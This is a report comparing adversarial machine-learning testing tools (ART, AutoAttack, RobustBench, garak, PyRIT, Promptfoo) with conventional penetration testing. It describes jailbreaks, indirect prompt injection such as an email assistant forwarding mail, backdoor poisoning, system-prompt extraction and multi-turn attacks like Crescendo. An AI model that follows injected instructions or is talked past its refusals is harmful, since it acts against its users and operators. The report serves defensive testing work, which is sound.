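# Automated testing of adversarial machine-learning defences, and how it compares with conventional security testing

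## What is being tested, and what it would mean for the tools to lag

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. To train a machine-learning model, developers supply examples, such as labelled photographs or a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs fit. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model follows. An attacker can therefore do harm without finding a bug in the ordinary sense, by choosing inputs that the learned rule gets wrong or training examples that corrupt the rule. Early cases in the 2000s involved spam filters and worm detection. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to compute inputs that neural networks get wrong.

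Developers add defences against these attacks, and someone has to test whether the defences work. Conventional computer security has long-standing practices for this. One is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find exploitable weaknesses. Another is the cyber range, an isolated replica of a network where people can run attacks and defences safely and repeatedly. Comparable software exists for machine learning, and this report examines the claim that it lags behind.

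### Six attacks

The usual reference for the attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The examples below come from this 2025 edition, which reworked the part on generative AI in the first version, published in January 2024, and added an index of attacks.

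An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model. Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition for images. Let f be the classifier and x an image of class y. An adversarial example is an image x + δ for which f(x + δ) = ŷ, with ŷ ≠ y, where the change δ usually has to satisfy ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. With p = ∞ the limit ε applies to each pixel value separately, and with p = 2 it applies to the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. The limit is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Stickers on a road sign exceed this limit, so the formula covers only some evasion attacks.

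Poisoning happens earlier, during training. In 2017 Gu and colleagues built BadNets by adding a small patch to some of the training images and changing those images' labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign that class to any picture with the patch. A model with such a backdoor can perform normally on pictures without the patch, so a tester who does not know the trigger has to guess it. Other poisoning attacks make the model less accurate overall, which ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal.

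In model extraction, the attacker steals the model. Tramèr and colleagues did this to several online prediction services, using only queries and their answers. A later team recovered one layer of commercial language models, also without inside access. Extraction is often a first step, since an attacker with a copy can prepare other attacks on the model in private. Vassilev and colleagues classify extraction under privacy, which in this field covers the secrecy of both the model and the data.

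Privacy attacks on the data include membership inference, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was in it reveals their diagnosis. A simple version, by Yeom and colleagues, relies on training lowering the model's error (its loss) on the training examples. The attacker computes the loss on the record and concludes that the record was in the set if that loss is below the average loss over training examples.

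A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In one case, a chatbot refuses a request when a forbidden word appears in plain letters, but supplies the harmful information when the user draws the word in ASCII art, as a picture made of keyboard characters. One explanation is that safety training covered a narrower range of inputs than the model can process.

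In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in content that a model reads, to make the model act against its user or operator. For example, an attacker might send a message containing an instruction to forward certain mail to an outside address, and an assistant built into the recipient's email program might read the message and comply. The weakness arises because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues liken it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They call attacks through third-party content "indirect" prompt injection, and also use "prompt injection" for instructions that the user types in. Here the term means only the indirect kind.

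Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) classifies attacks by whether the attacker controls test data or training data, and by whether the target is integrity (wrong answers), availability (a useless system) or privacy. For generative systems, the NIST taxonomy adds a fourth aim, misuse, which includes jailbreaks, and a further capability, control over the documents and web pages that a model reads while in use.

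### Defences

A defence is any change to a model, its training or the surrounding system that is meant to make attacks fail. According to Carlini and colleagues, most defences for image classifiers follow one of three approaches. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly attack the model while it learns and add the resulting images, correctly labelled, to the training data. This takes a great deal of computing and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. Detection adds a separate classifier to identify tampered images so that the system can reject them. Input purification alters each incoming image, for instance by smoothing it, to try to remove the attacker's change.

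Vassilev and colleagues also name three classes of defence against evasion, but theirs are different: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (taking the classifier's most likely answer under random noise) and formal verification (trying to prove mathematically how the network behaves). Carlini and colleagues describe what researchers commonly propose, whereas the NIST list contains what has so far proved resilient. It omits detection and purification, although both are common.

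The other attacks require different defences. Developers can remove poisoned data from the training set. They can train with differential privacy, which puts a mathematical bound on what an attacker can learn about any single record but does not protect against model extraction. For language models, they use safety training and filter inputs and outputs. Where a model may read hostile content, designers can assume that injections will sometimes work and give the model few permissions. A tool for testing defences may therefore have to handle anything from a training procedure to an access setting.

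### What a test assumes and what it reports

Any such test depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what they know, what they may change and what resources they have. The attacker's knowledge affects the method most. With white-box access, the tester sees the model's parameters and gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each part of the input changes. Finding an adversarial example then becomes an optimisation problem. Projected gradient descent shifts the image a little in the direction that favours a wrong answer, trims the total change back to the limit ε, and repeats. With black-box access, the tester sees only outputs, but can still estimate the gradient from many queries (recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues) or compute the attack on a substitute model and apply it to the target.

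White-box tests are meant to approximate the worst case, although they can look artificial because few outsiders have a company's model parameters. Real attackers may behave quite differently. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work the NIST survey cites, studied a commercial detector of phishing websites and found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything, so a tool that offered only gradient-based attacks would not have tested the methods they used.

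Two figures dominate the results. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a classifier still labels correctly after the attack has altered them within the allowed limit:

robust accuracy = (number of images i with f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ) / (number of images).

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack reaches its stated goal. NIST's glossary defines neither this term nor robust accuracy, and the choice of denominator changes the result. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack causes errors on 45 of those 90 while the other ten stay wrong, robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% if the tester counts only images the classifier originally got right, and 55% if every wrong label counts. The gap can be far wider for language models. If a tester tries ten jailbreaks on each of 100 forbidden requests, and for half of the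 requests exactly one of the ten works, the success rate is 5% by attempt and 50% by request. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field are "routinely incomparable" because papers differ in their assumptions and methods.

Tests also differ in whether the attack takes account of the defence. A static test replays the same known attacks against every defence, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned for the particular defence being tested. For example, a purifier might smooth every image before it is classified. In a static test, it would receive adversarial images computed against an unprotected classifier, and it would pass because smoothing removes the adversarial changes. An adaptive attacker would include the smoothing step in the calculation and look for a change that survives it. Many published defences have failed against attacks of this kind.

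### A model, a defence, a deployed system

Testing a model, testing a defence and testing a deployed system are easily confused, but they need different tests. Testing a model means measuring how it behaves under attack as it stands, for example how many of 100 forbidden requests it answers. Testing a defence means comparing the model with and without the defence, against an attacker who knows it is there, and measuring how much the defence worsens performance on ordinary inputs. Testing a deployed system covers the model and everything around it, including filters, connected tools, permissions and staff.

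Testing a model and testing the whole system can give different results. The phishing detector passed its uncertain cases to human analysts, who could still catch an image that confused the model. An email assistant may follow every injected instruction but do little damage if it has no permission to send mail. The reverse happens when a fairly robust model runs on a badly secured server. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, so a tool that covered only the attacks on their list would not test the whole system.

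The phrase "red teaming" adds to the confusion. Security teams generally use it to mean an exercise in which people imitate a real adversary attacking an organisation, often without warning its defenders, partly to see whether anyone notices. For AI, the NIST glossary defines it as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and risks of misuse. That definition doesn't require an intruder or a network, so a group of experts typing questions into a chatbot would meet it. The same survey also applies the phrase to a fully automated process in which one model writes attacks, a second receives them and a third scores the replies. A company that says it "red-teamed" its product may have done any of these.

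### What counts as lagging

A tool has to lag behind something. It may lag behind the attacks that skilled researchers can already carry out by hand, or behind the tools that conventional security teams use for comparable work. In either case a single overall verdict would hide too much, because a security-testing tool has several functions and can be good at one and poor at another. Five of them apply to any such tool, whether its target is a web server or a neural network:

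1. It covers the known attacks.
2. It finds new weaknesses.
3. Its verdict is reliable.
4. Its findings can be reproduced, and retested after a fix.
5. It fits into ordinary engineering work.

Whether the tools lag is a separate question for each function, and the answer may also differ between image classifiers, language models and AI agents (models that act through software tools).

Measuring a tool's coverage requires an agreed list of attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticises the NIST taxonomy as complex, noting that model poisoning alone has three identifiers, and sorts attacks by technique instead. It also adds attacks that it says NIST leaves out, including code injection and adversarial fine-tuning, though the second omission may partly be a difference in naming, since NIST's glossary has an entry for fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. Even so, a tool could cover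 most of one list and rather less of the other. Full coverage of either list would still not show how well the tool finds new weaknesses, which matters because a defence has to withstand attacks that nobody had foreseen when it was built.

The reliability of a test result depends on the test oracle, the rule that decides whether the test found a failure. For image classifiers the rule is nearly trivial, because the correct label is known and software can compare the classifier's output on attacked images with it. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues chose this problem for a benchmark. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement, and many tools use another model for this, called a judge, which can be wrong.

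The same researchers selected 211 papers that proposed defences against adversarial examples and came with public code, then tried to run the code. Most of it did not work after a few hours of effort, typically because of outdated libraries or missing instructions, and they could reproduce the defences in only 46 papers. They note that this does not make the other papers wrong. However, even a good testing tool cannot be used to retest a defence that nobody can run.

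Fit with engineering work is perhaps the easiest of the five to neglect. Vassilev and colleagues want the people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, but concede that this is often difficult and slow, so evaluations are less rigorous than they should be. Test results also apply only to the time of the test, because developers change their models and attackers find new methods. A team that ships a new version every week needs a test it can afford to run every week without waiting for a specialist.

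## Tools for testing classifiers

For about ten years, developers of image classifiers have had tests that are practical to repeat. Scoring is automatic because the labels are known. Neural-network frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow already compute gradients for training, and a white-box attack requires little else. Researchers who had written attack code for one paper began to share it in libraries, and other teams built larger testing systems on those libraries.

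### Libraries and testbeds

CleverHans, which Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues started in 2016, was the first widely used library. It was meant to give researchers standard implementations of attacks. Until then, researchers could report results against nominally the same attack while running different code, and a defence could score well because the attack was badly implemented. CleverHans covers only evasion attacks.

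Foolbox also covers only evasion. Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge released it in 2017. Many of its attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, whereas other tools test one fixed limit ε. A tester can then calculate robust accuracy at any ε as the share of images for which the smallest change found is larger than ε. Several of its attacks need only the model's final decision, so they suit black-box tests.

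IBM's researchers followed in 2018 with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which has by far the widest coverage of the group. PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* lists evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference, which is the library's name for privacy attacks on training data. The Linux Foundation's AI and data arm hosts ART, and the US defence research agency DARPA paid for part of the work. ART accepts decision trees and support vector machines as well as neural networks. It also includes defences such as JPEG compression, smoothing and several kinds of adversarial training, so a tester can compare a model with and without a defence in the same program.

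Some evasion attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) go beyond tiny changes to pixels. Its *art.attacks.evasion* page includes an adversarial patch, a printed image meant to fool a classifier wherever it appears in the picture. By default, ART optimises the patch over rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and sizes from a tenth of full scale upwards, because the camera may not be directly in front of it. The patch resembles the road-sign attack more closely than attacks that limit the change to each pixel do.

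TextAttack, which John Morris, Yanjun Qi and colleagues released in 2020, is for models that process text. A word cannot be adjusted slightly as a pixel can, so the image methods do not carry over directly. TextAttack splits every attack into four parts. A goal function defines success, such as a changed label. A transformation proposes edits, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym. Constraints reject edits that break the grammar or change the meaning too much, and a search method chooses which edits to try next. Against a classifier of film reviews, the program might replace the most influential words one at a time until a favourable review is classified as unfavourable. The constraints are the weak point, because if they let through a word that changes the meaning, the new label may be correct, but the program will still record a successful attack.

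Armory and Dioptra are testbeds, systems that run whole experiments using attacks from other sources. Two Six Technologies built Armory for DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception). The user writes a configuration file naming the dataset, model, defence, attack and measurements. Armory then runs the combination in a container, a packaged software environment that behaves the same way on another machine. Evaluators could therefore rerun another team's defence without rebuilding its setup.

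NIST's Dioptra has a similar design. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes a modular system in which researchers can easily swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. NIST has since added a web interface, and several teams can share components on one installation. Open development started in 2022, and the software left pre-release on 26 July 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*.

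Both testbeds take many of their attacks from ART. This kind of borrowing is common. SecML-Torch, a newer library, can call Foolbox for one of its main attacks, as its *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* shows, and security frameworks such as Microsoft's Counterfit and MITRE's Arsenal reuse the same collections. Reuse saves a lot of work, but it also means that running six tools does not amount to six independent checks, because an attack missing from ART is likely to be missing from the tools built on it.

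### One test in ART

To run a basic test, the tester first wraps the trained model in an ART object, specifying the loss function, input shape, number of classes and permitted range of pixel values. The wrapper lets the same attack code work on models from different frameworks. The tester then chooses an attack and a limit on how much it can change each image. For example, a course page, *implementing evasion attacks practical*, uses projected gradient descent with a limit of ε = 0.1 on each pixel, a step size of 0.01 and 40 steps. A single call returns an altered copy of every test image, and the tester runs the model on these copies to measure its robust accuracy.

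Projected gradient descent is the standard attack in all these libraries, and its update rule fits on one line:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and y is its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with that value. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step size α unless its gradient is zero. The projection Π then returns any pixel value more than ε from its original to the edge of the allowed range and keeps the result a valid image. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the method increases the loss. When the limit is on the overall size of the change, the usual version divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs.

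torchattacks, a library for PyTorch, has defaults of ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On the more familiar scale from 0 to 255, consider a pixel that begins at 100 and whose gradient stays positive. It rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108, where it stays until the gradient changes sign. In practice the attack usually starts from a random point within the limit, since the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide, and a tester can repeat the attack from several such points.

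The settings matter as much as the name of the attack. The course page's limit of 0.1 is more than three times the default in torchattacks, so "robust accuracy under projected gradient descent" means little unless the tester states ε. A bad choice of step size or number of steps weakens the attack without changing the stated threat model. Ten steps of 2/255 are enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16/255, but with only three, a model would look more robust because the search ended early. CleverHans has the same settings under other names.

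Two further mistakes are easy to make in ART. The first is to leave out the correct labels, in which case ART uses the model's own predictions instead. If the model already gets an image wrong, the attack then pushes the image away from the wrong answer and may land on the right one, which inflates the model's score. The second is to smooth the images separately after the attack, which makes the test static. ART lets the tester attach the smoothing step to the wrapped model instead, so the attack calculation includes it.

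heart-library's *Projected Gradient Descent*, a reference page for HEART, an extension of ART, reports accuracy before and after the attack together with peak memory and running time. A team can use such figures to decide how often it can afford the test.

### AutoAttack

A badly chosen step size can make a weak defence look strong, so Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack (2020) to run without the tester choosing one. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and the tester supplies only the model, the labelled images, the type of limit on the perturbation and its size, ε.

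The first attack is a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps of 2ε and records the best image so far. At intervals it checks whether the loss has risen often enough, and if not, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image. The loss is cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise in training.

Cross-entropy has a weakness. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by accident, just by multiplying all of the model's raw class scores (its logits) by a large number, although this changes none of the answers. The second attack therefore repeats the first with another loss, the difference of logits ratio:

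DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The z values are logits. The numerator subtracts the largest wrong-class logit from the correct class's logit, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 9, 5 and 1, and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −(9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, so scaling up the logits no longer defeats the attack. The standard version of AutoAttack uses a slightly different formula and targets up to nine likely wrong classes in turn.

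The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the classifier's answer. It treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat, moves to that boundary, and repeats from there while staying close to the original image. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is no larger than ε.

Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed square regions of the image and keeps a change if the resulting class scores are closer to a mistake. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image. It is mainly useful as a check on the other three, which can all fail together if the model's gradients are misleading.

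AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly at the start and all four attacks fail. To save time it passes only the survivors of each attack to the next. Suppose a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 images right. The first attack breaks 300 of them and leaves 550. The second breaks 40 more, and the third and fourth break 5 each:

850 − 300 − 40 − 5 − 5 = 500, so robust accuracy = 500/1,000 = 50%.

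The tester would have reported 55% if they had run only the first attack. FAB received only the 510 images that two strong attacks had failed to break, and Square Attack received only 505, so their small counts at the end do not mean that they are weak.

The software also prints warnings when a model has properties that could make the result unreliable. One appears when the model gives different outputs for the same image, since random noise can disrupt an attack that relies on a single gradient. The documentation then recommends a version that averages over repeated runs. Other warnings report gradients of exactly zero, outputs that look like probabilities where the attack needs logits, and models that run an optimisation while classifying. AutoAttack also warns when Square Attack breaks images that the white-box attacks could not, as with the five images at the end of the example. Square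 Attack uses less information than the white-box attacks and should not succeed where they failed, so the gradients they used may have been misleading.

These flags show the tester where the test may be failing, but they do not fix it. AutoAttack computes new images for each model but applies the same four methods to every defence, so it is still a static test in the sense used here. Such standard attacks have given badly misleading results on some published defences.

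### RobustBench

RobustBench, which Croce, Hein and colleagues launched in 2020, publicly ranks models using AutoAttack. Each ranking uses one dataset and sets a limit on how much an attack can alter an image. The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images, and allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. Developers submit a trained model, and the benchmark runs AutoAttack on it. The table orders models by robust accuracy and also shows their accuracy on unaltered images. If someone demonstrates a stronger attack on a listed model, the maintainers can use the lower robust accuracy.

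The ranking's rules exclude models whose gradients are mostly zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation loop during classification. These are three of the conditions that trigger warnings in AutoAttack. The exclusions make the remaining scores more trustworthy, but they also leave out many proposed defences. Input purifiers in particular often involve randomness or an optimisation loop.

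Users can also download many of the ranked models from RobustBench and load one with a single command. This may matter as much as the ranking, since most of the defence code that Carlini and colleagues tried did not run. A researcher with a new attack can test it on dozens of working defended models within an afternoon. But the ranking measures robustness to one narrow kind of change on one fixed set of images, so a high place in it is little evidence of robustness to stickers, blurring or cropping.

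### Poisoning, extraction, privacy and data other than images

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox offers far more evasion attacks than attacks of other kinds. Its documentation lists 56 evasion attacks (about 46 if versions of the same attack for different frameworks count once), including projected gradient descent, AutoAttack and Square Attack. The *art.attacks.poisoning* page describes 11 poisoning attacks, and the *art.attacks.extraction* page describes only three attacks for stealing models. These counts are a crude measure of coverage, since one good attack can be more useful than ten weak ones.

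Poisoning tests take more computation than evasion tests, which need no training. For a BadNets-style backdoor, the tester gives ART a function that adds the trigger, and ART returns altered images with new labels. The tester must then train a model on the poisoned data and measure its accuracy on clean images and how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen class. Subtler poisoning attacks leave the labels correct and alter the images so slightly that a person checking the data would probably miss the change. One of them, gradient matching, makes up to eight attempts of 250 passes each by default before the tester starts training the victim model.

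Several of ART's poisoning methods come from papers published between 2017 and 2020, and most of them target image classifiers. Newer libraries have not obviously filled the gap. For example, SecML-Torch's *secmlt.adv.poisoning* package offers a backdoor attack described as simple. Testers can use an attack module to show that a developer's training process would absorb a backdoor, but not to check whether a model that a company has downloaded already contains one. For that, they need the detection methods that ART lists under defences.

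Two of the three extraction attacks, Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets, both send inputs to the victim model, record its outputs and train a copy on them. The third tries to reconstruct the model's parameters by finding points where the output's slope changes abruptly, which reveal where individual neurons switch on. ART's version of this third attack handles only networks with two dense layers, which are far smaller than the models companies normally need to protect.

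When the attack finishes, ART returns the stolen model, and the tester must decide how to judge the copy. Its accuracy on the original task can differ from how often it agrees with the victim, including on the victim's mistakes. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) reports that research on model stealing has no unified way to report performance, and that many papers give only some of the relevant measures. It notes that robustness testing does have benchmarks, and argues that the lack of objective comparison for model stealing slows work on countermeasures in particular. More attack code alone would therefore not give testers a measure for extraction comparable to robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

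Privacy testing is somewhat better supported. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has modules for membership inference, for guessing a person's missing attributes, and for reconstructing training data. In the learned membership attack described on ART's *art.attacks.inference.membership_inference* page, the tester trains a second model to distinguish members of the training set from outsiders using the victim model's outputs or losses. The developer knows which records were in the training set, so the test oracle is as simple as for evasion. Maintenance is less certain. A specialised library for these attacks, spring-epfl's *mia*, is now read-only, with a notice that cites a lack of capacity and refers users to other projects.

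Beyond images, ART has a handful of evasion attacks on speech recognition and video, and a few on tabular data and malware. None of its 56 entries is listed as targeting text, which leaves TextAttack for testing text classifiers. AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio needs at least three classes, and the version that targets particular wrong classes needs four, but a spam filter or malware detector often has only two. A tester can drop the attack that uses this ratio, but the result is then no longer the standard one. A malware author also cannot change a program's bytes as freely as an image's pixels, because the program still has to run.

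### Maintenance in 2026

All six tools date from before 2025, and two show recent development. CleverHans appears to have had no release since 2021, and Foolbox and TextAttack appear to have had none since early 2024. Armory's last release, 0.19.2, was more than two years old in mid-2026, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*.

| Tool | Attacks | Latest release | Frameworks |
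|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Evasion | 4.0.0 (2021) | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX |
| Foolbox | Evasion | 3.3.4 (2024) | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX |
| ART | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, privacy | 1.20.1 (July 2025) | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn and several others |
| TextAttack | Evasion in text | 0.3.10 (2024) | PyTorch, TensorFlow |
| Armory | Evasion, poisoning | 0.19.2 (before mid-2024) | PyTorch, TensorFlow |
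| Dioptra | Whatever the user plugs in | 1.1.0 | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 |

An old library can still be useful. Projected gradient descent is the same calculation now as in 2017, and a copy of Foolbox that still installs will compute it correctly. Old libraries usually break because the software they depend on changes. Armory's last two releases, for example, both fixed failures involving np.object, a name from the numerical library NumPy. Once such fixes stop, a test that worked last year can fail to run even though neither the attack nor the model has changed.

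ART is in better condition than most of the other tools. Its latest version came out on 7 July 2025. It has been downloaded about 1.9 million times, including 27,716 times in a recent 30-day period, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. These counts include automated installations, so they overstate the number of users. An aggregator page, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, dates the last code change to 12 December 2025. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* records that version 1.20.0 added support for recent YOLO models, which detect objects in images, and removed the old frameworks TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the attacks that existed only for them. The documentation still lists both frameworks as supported.

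In 2026, security researchers reported flaws in ART itself. NIST's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) describes one in the component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning jobs on a cluster of computers. The component runs user-supplied text as code without checking it, so an attacker who controls certain settings can take over the machine. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists three such flaws in all versions up to 1.20.1, each with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. One lets a malicious model file run code when the test loads it.

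The flaws do not affect people who call ART directly from a script, because they do not use the Kubeflow component. But they do affect the teams that have automated their tests the most, and a team that checks models from outside suppliers has to load files it cannot trust. As of 8 July 2026, Red Hat's entry (2026) for the model-file flaw listed no fixed version.

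## Tools for testing language models and agents

A language model returns free text instead of a classifier's label, and an agent may also send messages, edit files or query a database. Testers therefore need attacks written in ordinary language and a way to decide whether a reply or an action counts as a failure. They usually have only black-box access, because most companies use their model through a supplier's online interface. Free tools for this work have existed since about 2023.

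### The common design

Most of the tools run each test in the same five stages. A source of attacks supplies text, either from a stored list or from another language model that writes it on demand. A transformation changes the form of the text, for instance by translating it or encoding it in Base64, which represents any data as a string of ordinary characters. A connector sends the result to the target and collects the reply. A rule or a judge then scores the reply, and the tool collects the scores in a report.

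Because the stages are separate, testers can combine them freely. A tool with 100 stored requests and eight transformations can send 900 different prompts, counting the originals, and a ninth transformation adds another 100. The total is a poor measure of coverage, since hundreds of those prompts may exploit the same weakness.

Each project has its own names for the parts:

| Stage | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
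|---|---|---|---|
| Attack source | Probe | Dataset and attack technique | Test case or plugin |
| Transformation | Usually inside the probe | Converter | Strategy |
| Connector | Generator | Target | Provider |
| Scoring | Detector | Scorer | Assertion |
| Report | Log files, with a separate list of successful attacks | Stored conversations that the user exports | Results page on the user's machine |

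Scoring is the hardest stage to automate. A simple rule searches the reply for a particular string. This works well when the attack tries to make the model print a code word, but badly for harmful content, since a refusal can repeat the forbidden word and a dangerous answer can avoid it. For harmful content, the tools use a judge, which also makes errors.

### garak

garak is a command-line scanner that Leon Derczynski started in 2023 and NVIDIA now maintains. The user names a model, and by default garak runs every probe it has against it. In NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the developers compare it with nmap and Metasploit, two standard programs for testing networks.

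Some probes use role-play prompts that tell the model it has no rules. Others encode a request or insert invisible characters into it. One group is designed to make the model recite its training data. Another prompts the model for code and checks whether the code relies on software packages that do not exist, because an attacker can register an invented package name and publish malware under it.

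In garak, a generator connects to the target. There are generators for the main commercial suppliers and for models that run on the user's own machine, as well as a general one for any web service that returns text, which lets a tester scan a finished chatbot together with its filters. Each probe comes with a list of suitable detectors, so the user doesn't have to match attacks with scoring rules.

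NVIDIA's default is ten replies per prompt, because the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. A result line such as 840/840 means that all 840 replies, ten for each of 84 prompts, looked acceptable. The line counts individual replies, so if every prompt had worked exactly once, it would read 756/840, a failure rate of only 10%.

One of NVIDIA's examples shows how a low failure rate can mislead. An old model, text-babbage-001, was vulnerable to only two of the encodings, while a more recent ChatGPT model was vulnerable to many more. The old model probably could not decode most of the messages, so its low failure rate was due to limited capability rather than any defence.

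Most of garak's probes replay prepared prompts, so a scan is mainly a static test. The atkgen probe is an exception. It uses a small language model to write messages and respond to the target's replies with further attempts. NVIDIA describes it as a prototype. The attacking model is a version of the 2019 model GPT-2 and is used only to provoke toxic language.

garak also uses "prompt injection" for encoded or overriding instructions that the user types in, so a good result on those probes says little about instructions hidden in incoming mail. Another group of probes, latentinjection, does hide instructions in documents such as a CV. But garak places the document in the prompt and scores the written reply, and no tool is there for the model to misuse.

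NVIDIA released version 0.15.0 of garak in May 2026, 0.16.0 in August and 0.17.0 in September, according to *Garak*, an assessment by the technology consultancy Rubinlake. The September version can group results by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. Rubinlake advises against using pass rates alone to decide whether a product is ready, or comparing them between garak versions. A new version may contain harder probes or stricter detectors, which would lower the pass rate of an unchanged model.

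### PyRIT

Microsoft's AI red team built PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) for its own work and released it in 2024. The team has used it in more than 100 operations, including tests of Copilot products and the Phi-3 models. PyRIT is a library for specialists, who choose an objective, a target, an attack technique and a scorer, and connect them in a script.

PyRIT's main strength is running attacks over several turns of conversation. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a customer-service chatbot will reveal its confidential instructions. PyRIT gives this objective to an attacker model, which writes an opening message. A converter may change the form of the message before it reaches the chatbot. A scorer then checks whether the reply contains the instructions. If it does not, the attacker model receives the reply and the score and writes another message. The loop ends when an attempt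 succeeds or the conversation reaches the turn limit.

Crescendo, one of PyRIT's built-in techniques, starts with an innocent question about the topic and moves towards the objective in small steps, each building on the previous answer. When the target refuses, PyRIT can delete that exchange from the conversation and try a different step. Tree of attacks with pruning works on several messages at once, discards those that have drifted off topic or scored poorly, and continues from the rest.

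These loops are only partly adaptive. The attacker model adjusts its wording to whatever defence is running, but a person has chosen the technique and objective in advance. Agents that choose the attacks themselves are more recent. Every extra turn also requires calls to the attacker model, the target and the scorer.

PyRIT stores every prompt, reply and score in a database. A tester who doubts the judge can therefore rescore the saved replies with a different judge, without attacking the target again. The database may contain harmful text and leaked data, so it needs protection.

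The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with the security organisation OWASP, examined how far PyRIT can test agents. The evaluators connected it to GPT-4 and to models on Microsoft's Azure service, and used two kinds of judge, one giving a yes-or-no verdict and the other a score from 1 to 5. They found that PyRIT supports multi-turn conversations and record-keeping well, but has no built-in model of an agent's permissions, state or tools.

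In one of their scenarios, an agent temporarily receives a higher role, loses it, and then gets a request that only the higher role may carry out. PyRIT can describe this situation to a language model and score the answer, but the score only measures how the model responds. A real system might still block an action the model agrees to carry out, because the account no longer has the permission, and a refusal from the model is no evidence that the permission was ever withdrawn.

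The Cloud Security Alliance also reported in June 2026 that PyRIT had no official curated library of attack patterns, so users had to assemble their own. Microsoft has since reorganised the tool. Rubinlake's *PyRIT* dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July and version 1.1.0 to 4 September. Version 1.0.0 added some techniques from garak, including one called web injection.

The same version renamed basic concepts and changed how PyRIT stores conversations, so old scripts and results need conversion. This makes it harder for a team to compare this year's test with last year's. Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* lists 1.1.0 as the current release.

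### Promptfoo

Promptfoo can run tests as part of continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds and tests a program whenever someone changes the code. A configuration file kept with the code lists the prompts, the models, the test inputs and the assertions that a reply must satisfy. An assertion may be a fixed rule, such as that a customer's account number must not appear, or an instruction to a judge model. If a test fails, the server can block the change.

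Promptfoo can also generate the attacks. The user describes the application's purpose, and plugins write inputs that test for chosen risks, such as leaking another customer's data. Strategies then encode or rephrase these inputs, and some spread the attack over several turns of conversation with the target. The tool can save the generated inputs and reuse them on the next build, which makes the two builds comparable but also makes that part of the test static.

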